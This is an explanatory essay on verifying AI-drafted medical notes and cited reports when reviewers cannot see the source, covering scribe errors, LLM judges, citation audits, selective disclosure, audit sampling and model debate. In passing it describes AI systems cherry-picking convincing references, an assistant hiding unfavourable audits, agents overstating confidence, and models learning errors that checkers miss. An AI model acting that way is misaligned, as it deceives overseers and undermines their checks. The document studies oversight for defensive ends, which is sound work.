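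Other readers of the note could not have spotted many of the mistakes. A pianist made an appointment because of hand pain, but the note recorded no pain. A cardiologist repeatedly wrote that another patient denied symptoms, without having asked about them. The researchers classified 356 reports of very serious mistakes. In 24, patients disputed details of the physical examination, and some said that parts of it had never happened. Another 24 concerned conversations that patients said never happened, such as counselling about a treatment.

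The survey predates today's ambient scribes, so it shows what patients can find rather than how often AI makes mistakes. Bell and colleagues compare their 21% with a 7% error rate in documents produced by speech recognition. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of patients, many of whom had read several notes, and the second is errors per 100 words. The individual reports better support the researchers' conclusion that patients catch more than transcription errors.

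Nobody verified the reports, and only 21.7% of the patients invited took part. Some reports may reflect disagreements with a clinician rather than errors. A patient may also have reasons to dispute an accurate note, for instance if it records drug use that could affect a job.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that notes are accurate. Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with no education beyond high school. This is probably because some patients read more notes, understand more of the terminology or feel more confident challenging a doctor, since clinicians seem unlikely to make twice as many mistakes in graduates' notes. If so, a clinic that leaves the checking to patients would miss more errors in the notes of those with less education.

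Patients who find a mistake can't always get it corrected. Some patients in the survey praised clinicians who fixed errors at once, but others never heard back or were told nothing could be changed. Gerke and Simon recommend telling patients about their right to correct their records, without making them feel responsible for catching errors.

### Later readers and LLM judges

A later reader of a note usually has the least information to check it against, and may act on it anyway. One patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer. A note gave the diagnosis as "disseminated cancer", meaning cancer that has spread, and another physician who read it offered the patient condolences.

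Later readers catch errors better when they have a second document to compare. Another patient noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the full report listed three. Her physician had read only the summary, and the correction changed her treatment. But comparing documents doesn't reveal an error that clinicians copied from one to the next.

Readers also need to know whether anyone has reviewed what they are reading. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, some dictated notes went unsigned for weeks or months, and other staff could open them during that time.

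An LLM judge can check every note without getting tired, but it can use only the files it is given. If it has only the note, it is in the same position as a later reader. If it also has the transcript, its most useful role may be to show a person where to look. Fox and colleagues chose ten notes on which their fact-by-fact checker and an ordinary LLM judge had reached opposite conclusions. A physician who wasn't told which conclusion came from which system agreed with the fact-by-fact checker on all ten. The physician was on the research team and the sample is tiny, but the result suggests that clinicians can make good use of a specific warning, such as one about a missing allergy.

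### When two reviewers disagree

A clinician and a patient may remember a visit differently, leaving someone who wasn't there to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked a related question about how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice doesn't understand. He described five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of the two experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

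A dispute about a private conversation involves an access gap, unlike the capability gap of Goldman's novice. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, one patient complained that a clinician had documented a discussion of an injection's risks and benefits when, according to the patient, the clinician had said only that he had given hundreds of these injections.

Arguments don't help much here. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from watching two experts debate, for example if only one could keep answering objections. But the clinician and the patient can do little more than repeat what they remember, unless one of them mentions a detail that someone can check, such as a leaflet. A fluent explanation from the AI that drafted the note would help even less, since a language model can generate an equally fluent defense of an invented sentence.

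Other people's agreement counts only if they have their own access to the event. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their number adds nothing to his credibility. Similarly, agreement among five clinicians who have only read the same note does not make the note more credible, but a nurse who was in the room for the injection can compare the note with what they saw.

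The clinician's credentials show only that he was able to explain the risks. Evidence of access, such as a staff log recording that the nurse was in the room, would be more useful.

A reviewer's interest in what the record says is still relevant. A clinician benefits from a record that he warned the patient, especially if the patient later sues, while the patient might benefit if the record showed no warning. A police officer who certifies an AI-drafted report of his own arrest has a similar conflict. An interest is a good reason to look for another witness, but it doesn't prove that an account is false.

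Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. A note of an unrecorded conversation can never be checked this way, but a clinic can measure how reliable its reviewers are on other notes. It could plant errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, or compare reviewed notes with recordings that patients have allowed it to keep. The results would apply to unrecorded visits only if the reviewers were equally careful when they knew nobody could check their work.

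### Assigning each claim to someone who can know it

When one person signs a note, the signature covers claims that no one person can confirm alone. It is better to sort the claims by kind and send each kind to someone who can know whether they are true.

| Kind of claim | Who should confirm it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient felt, did or took at home | The patient | Which passages the patient read or heard, and when |
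| What the clinician observed, concluded or planned | The clinician | The time since the visit, and whether the clinician used memory or written notes |
| The exact words someone used | A person with the recording | Which passages that person played |
| Test results, prescriptions and appointments | Anyone who can open the original entry | Which entry they opened |
| Consistency and missing fields | A later reader or an LLM judge | The files and instructions the reviewer had |

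Checking every sentence would take too long, so a clinic should start with claims that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as allergies, changes in medication, diagnoses and follow-up plans. The clinician could read the allergies and medicines back before the patient leaves, while both still remember the conversation. Any check against the recording has to happen before the clinic deletes it.

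Each reviewer should be able to correct a claim, confirm it or mark it "unable to confirm". Without the third option, a clinician who can't remember whether a patient mentioned a family history of stroke will be tempted to approve the claim as drafted. If nobody can confirm an important claim, the clinic should mark it as unconfirmed in the note and ask the patient again.

When the reviewer is a model, the record should include its instructions. Fox and colleagues tested an LLM judge already in use whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors".

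For a visit with no surviving audio, the record might read: "Examination and plan confirmed by the clinician from memory, three hours after the visit. Allergies read back to the patient. Medication doses not checked against the prescription." A pharmacist who receives that note knows to check the doses before dispensing.

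## Using quotations and citations in place of the source

A reviewer who can't consult a whole source may still be able to check a small part of it. Many AI tools attach evidence to their claims, such as a quotation, a link to a web page or, in some medical software, a timestamp from the consultation. The reviewer then has to compare one sentence with one passage, which takes far less time than reading the source.

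Suppose a drafted note says "no chest pain" and attaches the patient's words, "No, no pain today." Software can check whether the excerpt exists by searching the transcript for an exact match. A reader can judge whether it supports the claim, and might object that "today" leaves out the rest of the week. But if the patient said ten minutes later that her chest tightens when she climbs stairs, the excerpt is unrepresentative, and only someone with the whole transcript can find that out.

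Software can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. It needs a copy of the source to do this, so the method suits cases where the system has the source and the reviewer doesn't. Some debate experiments use it to mark quotations that software has found in a text hidden from the judge. Like Nabla's fact-checker, a search of the transcript would accept a drug name that the speech recogniser invented. It also would not reveal omissions.

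### Quotations as an aid to human raters

Researchers first attached quotations to AI answers on a large scale to help people rate the answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could copy passages from the web pages it visited, and it then wrote its answer from those passages. Raters could check the answer against the passages without doing their own research, which the team considered difficult and subjective.

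Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time. The researchers had removed the citations for the second comparison, so it can't show whether citations helped. Neither figure measures how often the passages supported the answers.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) measured how well quotations supported a model's answers. Their system, GopherCite, gave each answer with one quotation from a page found through Google. When the model was quoting, the software restricted it to text that appeared word for word in the page, so raters did not have to check that the quotation existed. They judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

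GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. On the factual questions, answers and evidence chosen by people passed 83.5% of the time. Correct answers paired with a random sentence from the right article passed only 3.5% of the time, so the raters were not approving every answer that came with a quotation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its pass rates on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

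A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages this kind of mistake. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the true answer is hard to support with a quotation.

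Both teams also recognised that an excerpt may not represent its source. GopherCite's reward model, the program that learned to predict the raters' judgments, was given only the excerpt, not the full page, to match what people would see. If the next paragraph on the page contradicted the excerpt, the contradiction would go undetected unless the rater happened to know the subject. Nakano and colleagues write that their own procedure encouraged models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They also warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on the answers too much.

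### How often citations hold up

Newer tools, often called deep research agents, search the web repeatedly and write long reports with many citations. Some of those citations have links that don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of the cited web addresses were fabricated.

The same paper summarises two tests of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The results aren't directly comparable, because DRACO's 65% is a score against rubrics, not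 a share of citations. Newer systems may do better.

Such tests can overstate reliability if they assume that the cited pages exist. For example, if 10% of a report's links are fabricated and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all its links support their claims.

A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links opened, whether the pages were relevant and whether the cited claims were factually accurate. The models did worst on accuracy, which also fell as they searched more deeply, while the other two measures stayed stable. A reviewer who only checked that the links opened would not notice the decline.

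A real reference can still be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) compared the references in literature surveys written by several AI research systems. One competitor, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a rival system made this comparison and reported no invented references among their own system's 894, so an independent audit would be more convincing. Still, the comparison shows how a system could do well when reviewers check only whether its references exist, yet provide little useful evidence.

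Fabricated references have also reached published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference, and by early 2026 one in 277 did.

Even deciding whether a reference exists can require a person. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspect references in computing-education research and confirmed 30 as fabricated after a cautious manual check. A real reference can fail to match a database because an author mistyped the title or because the database is incomplete. Because the check was cautious, the other 434 may include fabricated references that the researchers could not prove were fabricated.

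### Can a sceptical reader force full disclosure?

Economists were studying selective evidence long before AI systems began citing sources. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer knows this and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom proved that the salesman will then disclose everything relevant to the purchase, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

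Suppose a scribe's vendor gives a hospital an AI assistant to answer questions about the product. Three audits of the scribe exist. The assistant is instructed to show every favourable audit and hide every unfavourable one, but it can't alter any of the audits.

If the hospital knows that there are three audits and sees only two, it can assume that the third is bad. The vendor therefore gains nothing by hiding a bad audit and would hurt itself by hiding a good one.

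Now suppose the hospital doesn't know whether two or three audits exist and considers each equally likely. It also thinks that each audit is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, whatever the others found. The assistant shows it two favourable audits. This could have happened in two ways:

| What exists | Probability beforehand | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two audits, both favourable | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | Two favourable audits |
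| Three audits, one of them unfavourable | 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 | Two favourable audits |

The probability that the assistant is hiding an unfavourable audit is therefore:

(3/16) / (3/16 + 1/8) = 60%

The hospital can no longer work out the truth by being sceptical. If it assumes that a vendor is hiding a bad audit, it will be wrong 40% of the time, and a vendor with only two audits can't prove that there isn't a third. A vendor that is hiding one benefits because the hospital can't be certain that it exists.

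Milgrom's result depends on several assumptions:

- The reader knows what evidence could exist and can tell when something is missing. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Nobody can forge the evidence.
- The reader knows which conclusion the sender favours.
- The reader can take in all the evidence.

Exact matching can protect against forged quotations. The reader can also reasonably guess that a tool's excerpts will support what it has already written. The other two assumptions usually fail. Someone checking a medical note doesn't know how many times the patient mentioned her chest, and tools use excerpts because the reviewer can't read everything. Milgrom also studied a buyer who could absorb only a limited number of facts, in which case the salesman could be expected to report the most favourable ones. GopherCite is an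 extreme example of this limit because it provides only one quotation.

The argument also requires a sender who responds to the reader's scepticism. A salesman might disclose more because he knows that silence will count against him. But a pharmacist's suspicion won't change how finished software selects its quotations, although the developer could train it to select them differently.

Jiang (2019) gives another example of unknown evidence in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*. A new hedge fund trades privately before it seeks outside investors, then shows them its recent returns. The investors don't know when trading began, so they can't tell whether even a long record leaves out earlier losses. An audio excerpt can mislead in the same way if it begins just after the patient mentions a symptom.

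Including some unfavourable evidence doesn't prove that a selection is fair. In Jiang's model, a manager may disclose some early losses that he could have left out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender does best by choosing a conclusion, possibly an exaggerated one, and showing data that looks like real data would if that conclusion were true. By the same logic, an AI report that cites nine studies in favour of a treatment and one against may look balanced even if the tool found five against.

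### How people read selected evidence

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle this problem in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. One participant, the sender, saw a hidden state and a pool of noisy but genuine signals about it. The sender could show either one or three signals to a second participant, the receiver, who then guessed the state. Senders wanted the guess to be high, whatever the state was. In different versions of the experiment, the pool held 10 signals, 50, or only as many as the sender could show.

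With larger pools, senders mostly stopped staying silent to hide bad signals and showed their best signals instead. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough, and their guesses were still too high. Their errors were of similar size whether the sender withheld evidence or selected it. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. A minority of senders refused to show high signals when the true state was low, which made communication more honest than the theory predicted.

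These receivers knew how large the pool was, but a reviewer of an AI report usually doesn't, and so has even less basis for deciding how sceptical to be.

Farina and colleagues also conclude that requiring senders to show a fixed number of signals achieves little when they have many to choose from, because they can easily find enough favourable ones. This casts doubt on a rule that an AI tool should supply three quotations for every claim.

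Telling the reviewer what the excerpts came from would be more useful. To help check "no chest pain" in the note, a separate search program could return and count every passage that mentions the chest, pain or tightness. It might miss a patient who said "it grabs me here", but it would not favour passages that agree with the note. For a research report, the tool could list every page it opened. Nakano and colleagues, for example, could inspect WebGPT's entire browsing process. The list would show which pages the tool read but didn't cite, though it would not include pages the tool never found.

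*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research tools link every key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions between sources and keep the effort of checking low. Showing contradictions is especially useful to a reviewer who cannot see the source. If the reviewer asks for the strongest passage against "no chest pain", a tool might return the remark about the stairs. If it returns nothing, that is weaker evidence, since the same tool may have missed the remark when it wrote the note.

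### When nobody opens the source

Citations help only if someone checks them. In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page report on its shortage of health workers, written by the consulting firm Deloitte for nearly $1.6 million. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, later found that the report cited papers that did not exist, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The report used some of these papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. It also credited real researchers with work they had never done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said she had worked with only three of the six other people named as her co-authors.

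Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and not to write the report. It promised corrections and said these would not affect the findings. That may be true if other evidence supported the findings. But readers can't learn what that evidence was from a citation to a paper that doesn't exist.

Unlike someone reading a note drafted from erased audio, the reviewers of this report could have checked its citations. One of the false citations named a real journal, the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, and anyone could have searched its database for the paper. A reviewer could also have emailed Tomblin Murphy. An official who looked for the paper would have found that it didn't exist, which is what the check was meant to discover. The report's length may explain why nobody checked.

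A similar failure had already occurred in Australia, where a researcher found that a Deloitte report for the national government cited nonexistent papers and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee. Brake (2026) reported in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that a Canadian watchdog said it could not investigate the provincial report. Internal emails also showed that Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to the original investigation.

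A review record should distinguish a source that the reviewer could not obtain from one that the reviewer did not open, so that the next reader knows whether to look for other evidence or check the source. If someone opened the source, the record should also show whether they read the whole document or only the quoted passage. An official who reads one quoted sentence from a real study can confirm that it supports the report, but may not know that the next page explains why the result did not hold up.

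## Spending a limited number of checks against the source

Sometimes a reviewer can check only some outputs against the source. A clinic that has to request each recording from restricted storage and pay someone to listen to it might check only 100 of the 10,000 notes it produces in a year. Which notes it should check depends on its aim, and a plan that serves one aim can be nearly useless for another. The clinic may want to estimate how often notes are wrong, to find and correct particular wrong notes, or to deter carelessness among the people who produce and approve notes.

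### What 100 random checks can establish

Suppose the clinic picks 100 notes at random, compares them with their recordings and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If 3% of all the notes were seriously wrong, the chance of drawing 100 good ones would be:

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

A clean sample would be even less likely at higher rates, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks rule out rates above 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks.

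Now suppose that 2% of the notes are seriously wrong. The chance that 100 random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The clinic would therefore probably learn that it had a problem, but most of the errors would remain. About 200 of the 10,000 notes would be wrong, and the clinic could expect to check only two of them. Rarer errors would probably go undetected. If one note in 1,000 were dangerous, 100 checks would have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

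If the clinic checks randomly chosen sentences from its notes, it can find fabrications but not omissions. To estimate omissions, it has to start from randomly chosen recordings, or passages of them, and check whether the important facts are in the notes.

A random audit needs no theory of how the AI makes mistakes. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), though, auditors must draw items independently, give every item some chance of selection, know what that chance is, and label the items correctly. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, given how many errors physicians missed in the messaging experiment. If the clinic's checkers notice only half of the serious errors, 100 clean checks rule out serious error rates above about 6%, not 3%. The estimate also applies only to the software that produced the sampled notes, so the clinic should draw a new sample after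 a major update.

### Why convenient checks mislead

Clinics will want to check the notes that look suspicious. Suppose a program flags 200 of 1,000 notes, and 30% of the flagged notes and 5% of the other 800 are wrong. Then 60 + 40 = 100 notes are wrong, a true error rate of 10%.

If the clinic checks 100 flagged notes and 20 unflagged ones, it will find about 30 errors in the first group and one in the second. Dividing 31 by 120 gives an error rate of 26%, which is far too high. The clinic can correct this because it knows each note's chance of selection. It checked half of the flagged notes, so each error there stands for two. It checked one in 40 of the unflagged notes, so the error there stands for 40:

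(30 × 2 + 1 × 40) / 1,000 = 10%

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. The estimate is right on average but can vary a lot from sample to sample, because it depends heavily on the 20 unflagged notes. With no error among them the estimate would have been 6%, and with two it would have been 14%.

Weighting can't help if some notes had no chance of selection. If the clinic checked only the 200 flagged notes, it would find 60 errors, but the true error rate across all notes could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Convenient samples have the same defect. The recordings that Nabla's users choose to keep, for example, exclude every patient who refused consent and every visit the clinician chose not to store. Patients may be more likely to refuse when the subject is sensitive, and nobody can tell from the stored recordings whether the scribe does worse on those visits.

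Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the correction on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions with known solutions. They sorted the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence. For each way of dividing the checks among the bands, they simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The estimates centred on the model's true accuracy of 80.5%. The correction works even if the stated confidence is unreliable, because it uses that confidence only to sort the answers. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands got more checks, but 4.6 points when every band got the same number, because equal division used too many checks on bands with few answers.

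An LLM judge might seem to offer a cheaper estimate, because it can score every output. But its own mistakes distort the result, and people must check some outputs to measure them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct notes and 40% of faulty ones. If it accepts 80% of all notes, the share that is correct is:

(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 80%

The denominator is the gap between the two acceptance rates, so when that gap is small, a slight error in measuring either rate causes a large error in the estimate. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels each approach would need for the same precision. Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and answering model, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, only about three percentage points more than a judge that accepted everything.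 Relying on it would take about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

Judges are more useful for ranking systems than for measuring an error rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports 94% ranking accuracy at one-fourteenth the cost of full labelling, using reference labels for only 5% of the outputs.

### Finding particular errors

Random checks are an inefficient way to catch individual errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random auditing as a baseline. To miss no more than 10% of errors, a random audit has to check 90% of the outputs. A reviewer who can check fewer needs some indication of where the errors are.

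A good indication of where an error is likely to be can help a lot when checks are limited. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) planted errors in sequences of actions by AI agents and allowed one check per sequence. Checking the most doubtful action, judged by a second model's probabilities, led to a repair 92% of the time on one dataset, compared with 42% for a random choice. On another dataset, the figures were 65% and 40%. However, on a third set of tasks, the confidence signal was no better than chance.

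The order of checking may also matter. A simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) gave an auditor more cases than it could review. The auditor caught 56.2% of biased decisions when it took cases in order of arrival and 79.2% when it took the riskiest first, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

For medical notes, the available signals are probably weaker. A clinic that chose which notes to check by how odd they looked would have missed most of the errors in the census of three scribes. It might do better to choose by how serious an error would be, and check as many new allergies and changed doses as it can. More checks do not always improve a decision, since a few fact checks made the judge worse in one debate experiment.

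### When the chance of a check deters

A check can also prevent errors that nobody would have found. Suppose a clinic pays reviewers to compare notes with recordings, and a reviewer can save $4 worth of time by signing a note without listening. The clinic repeats some of the reviews and fines anyone it catches. Skipping the work gains the reviewer $4 but costs, on average, the chance of being caught times the fine. Doing the work is therefore the better choice when:

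chance of a check × penalty > gain from misreporting

If the clinic repeats 5% of reviews, the fine has to exceed $80, assuming a repeat always exposes a skipped review. That assumption is optimistic, because most notes are correct whether or not anyone listened. If repeats expose only half of the skipped reviews they cover, the fine has to exceed $160. A log of which recordings the reviewer played would be better evidence of skipping.

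Economists call this kind of problem *costly state verification*, after a model that Robert Townsend published in 1979. In a common version, a lender funds a project, and only the borrower sees how much it earns unless the lender pays for an inspection. Without inspections, the borrower would always say the project had failed, but inspecting every project would waste money. The solution is to set a fixed repayment and inspect only when the borrower says she can't make it. The lender doesn't need to verify a report of success, because the borrower would lose money by inventing one.

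By the same reasoning, the clinic should concentrate its checks on claims that benefit whoever makes them. It should repeat some of the reviews that a reviewer certifies as complete, since nobody gains by falsely reporting that a review is unfinished.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to many people who can choose among several false claims. One of its examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each type of claim, and applicants then decide what to report. The agency has to audit each type often enough to offset what a false claim pays, or people will switch to whichever false claim is still worth making.

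The agency also has to keep its promise to audit, even though audits find nothing once everyone is honest and stopping them would save money. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worth its cost. At equilibrium, the audit rate equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the audit rate and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged, a result known as the *paradox of penalties*. In the laboratory experiments the paper cites, higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than this theory predicts.

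### Penalties for people and for models

The deterrence condition assumes that someone knows the truth, gains from misreporting it and anticipates the penalty. An AI scribe whose training is finished may not fit any of these assumptions. When it invents a drug during a pause, it may not be hiding an accurate version. It also won't behave differently if a clinic audits more often, unless a developer retrains it or someone mentions the audits in its instructions. The vendor is a better target for deterrence because it could lose the contract.

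Some models respond to incentives they can read about. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that LLM agents overstated their confidence when their reports affected how a system allocated its resources. They overstated it much less under scoring rules that rewarded honesty, if they had help calculating their payoffs. The paper's guarantee for its audit-based rule assumes that agents maximise their average payoff and don't plan ahead, but real models may not behave that way.

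In training, a penalty is a low score that the developer's software uses to adjust the model, making similar outputs less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense, without assuming that the model reasons about rewards. A person may obey a rule because of a fine they have never paid, but a model in training learns from the outputs it produced and the scores they received, so a huge penalty applied once in 1,000 outputs gives it a rare and erratic signal. If wrong answers that nobody checks receive the normal reward, training can make them more common. A model penalised only for the errors a checker notices may also learn to make errors that the checker misses.

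### Random review of answers nobody flagged

Agarwal and colleagues propose a training procedure meant to prevent this. It involves a *solver* that answers questions, an *auditor* (a second model) that looks for wrong answers, and a more expensive *judge*, which could be a person.

1. The solver answers or declines to answer.
2. The auditor reads the answer and flags it if it seems wrong.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, plus a random share of the rest. The system makes this random choice after the answer and the flag are final, and hides it from both models.
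4. The judge's verdicts determine the rewards. If a random review exposes an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward.

An auditor that stays silent therefore can't hide every error. The developer can also estimate overall quality by weighting the judged answers, as in the clinic's calculation. Answers the judge never saw should not be recorded as correct.

Random review deters wrong answers only if the penalty is large enough and the procedure condemns wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the judge reviews every flagged answer and 5% of unflagged ones, and condemns 90% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the right ones. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a wrong answer has about a 56% chance of being condemned and a right one about 1.5%. The penalty must then be at least about 1.8 times the gain from answering wrongly. If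 the auditor never flags anything, the chances fall to 4.5% and 0.5%, and the penalty must be at least 25 times the gain.

The researchers have not tested this procedure. They trained two copies of a small coding model, one to write programs and one to find bugs, and ran ground-truth tests on the programs. Their main innovation, a controller that kept changing the rewards, cut the share of wrong programs from 61.9% to 28.6%, while training with fixed rewards left it near 60%. On a separate benchmark, 56.8% of programs were wrong, against 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions, but the model declined more problems and solved fewer overall. Each result comes from a single training run.

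One failed version illustrates the paradox of penalties. As the solver improved under fixed rewards, the auditor had less to gain from looking for bugs, and partway through training the auditor was declining to flag 99.7% of the time.

Coding suits this method because tests can show whether a program works. For a medical note, the judge would need the recording. Without it, the judge's verdict would be another guess, and random review would only train the models to write what the judge guesses is correct.

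### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

Zhang and colleagues ask how someone can decide whether to accept a single claim from a model that may be arguing for something false. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is booked in two rooms at once. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

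If the schedule has a conflict, it fails at least one requirement. With 100 requirements, checking one at random has at least a 1% chance of finding a failure, so a false claim that there is no conflict passes each check at most 99% of the time. This limit holds however persuasive the model's explanation is, because the organiser relies on the records instead.

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each passed check, she divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, she accepts the claim only once the score reaches 20. She rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The researchers prove that the 5% limit holds however the model adapts its answers, and they allow for mistakes by the organiser. If she carries out a check correctly only 90% of the time, the highest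 probability that a false claim passes it rises from 99% to 99.1%.

The proof also shows that the organiser would need 332 passed checks to accept a schedule with 100 requirements at that level of reliability. Each check could mistakenly fail a good schedule, and over 332 checks at least one almost certainly would. It would be easier to go through all 100 requirements once.

Random checks work much better when each one can expose an error anywhere in the output. Freivalds' check, a test of matrix multiplication, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so with exact arithmetic its chance of passing five times is at most about 3%. Nobody has an equivalent for notes of a consultation, where one sentence can be false without affecting the others. A clinic could settle for a weaker claim, such as that fewer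 than 3% of its notes are seriously wrong. As before, it would then need to check about 100 notes and find no serious errors.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another without following the method's prescribed checks or scoring rule. They did not test the method on people. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers from a stronger model and 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. This is a reason to accept answers based on checks with a known chance of exposing an error, rather than on whether an answer holds up under questioning. The researchers exclude tasks whose evidence is unavailable.

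### Dividing the budget

A clinic that wants both to estimate its error rate and to correct errors should split its checks between the two goals. The table uses the same 1,000 notes as before, of which 200 are flagged. Of the flagged notes, 30% are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The table assumes 120 checks and a checker who makes no mistakes.

| How the clinic spends 120 checks | Errors it finds, on average | Typical error in its estimate of the 10% rate |
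|---|---|---|
| All on flagged notes | 36 | No usable estimate |
| 100 flagged, 20 unflagged | 31 | 3.9 percentage points |
| 60 flagged, 60 unflagged | 21 | 2.4 percentage points |
| At random from all notes | 12 | 2.6 percentage points |

The clinic still has to choose notes at random within each group. The even split then beats a purely random sample on both counts, because the flags separate notes with very different error rates. If the flags were no better than chance, the clinic would gain nothing by favouring flagged notes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which random checks outperformed confidence-guided checks when the confidence scores were unreliable and the errors were correlated.

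A clinic rarely knows in advance how good its flags are. Gibbs and colleagues offer a way to adjust as the results come in. An expert checks every output whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-checks a fixed share of the rest, say 5%. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, since it represents about 20 errors, most of which were missed. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors missed settles near a target the user chose, whatever the quality of the scores, though poor scores require more checking.

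This guarantee assumes that the expert is always right, and the method needs many errors to learn from. With 5% spot checks and only 50 errors in total, the proven limit on the gap between the target and the actual share is more than 40 percentage points. The method therefore suits a company that screens thousands of outputs better than a small clinic with rare but serious mistakes.

Targeted checks can't replace random ones, even when they find more errors. Zhang and colleagues let their organiser follow up suspicious answers, but she can't give a passed follow-up more credit than the random draws justify. If only one check in five is random, she needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

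A small clinic could reasonably start by deciding how many of its checks to make on a random sample of visits. Sixty random checks that find no errors would rule out an error rate above about 5%. If that is precise enough, the clinic can use the remaining checks on allergies, doses and flagged notes. It should draw the random sample before any recordings reach their deletion date, and should not tell clinicians which visits are in it until they have signed the notes.

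## Letting two models argue before a judge who cannot read the source

A reviewer who can make only a few checks must choose which ones. In debate, two AI models that have read the source argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to show the reviewer whatever weakens the other's case. Suppose a drafted note says that a patient had no chest pain. One model defends the note, and the other objects that she mentioned tightness on the stairs. The defender replies that she meant her breathing. The attacker then quotes her as saying "my chest goes tight." The reviewer now only needs to find out whether she said those four words, which someone with the recording of the twenty-minute consultation could check in seconds.

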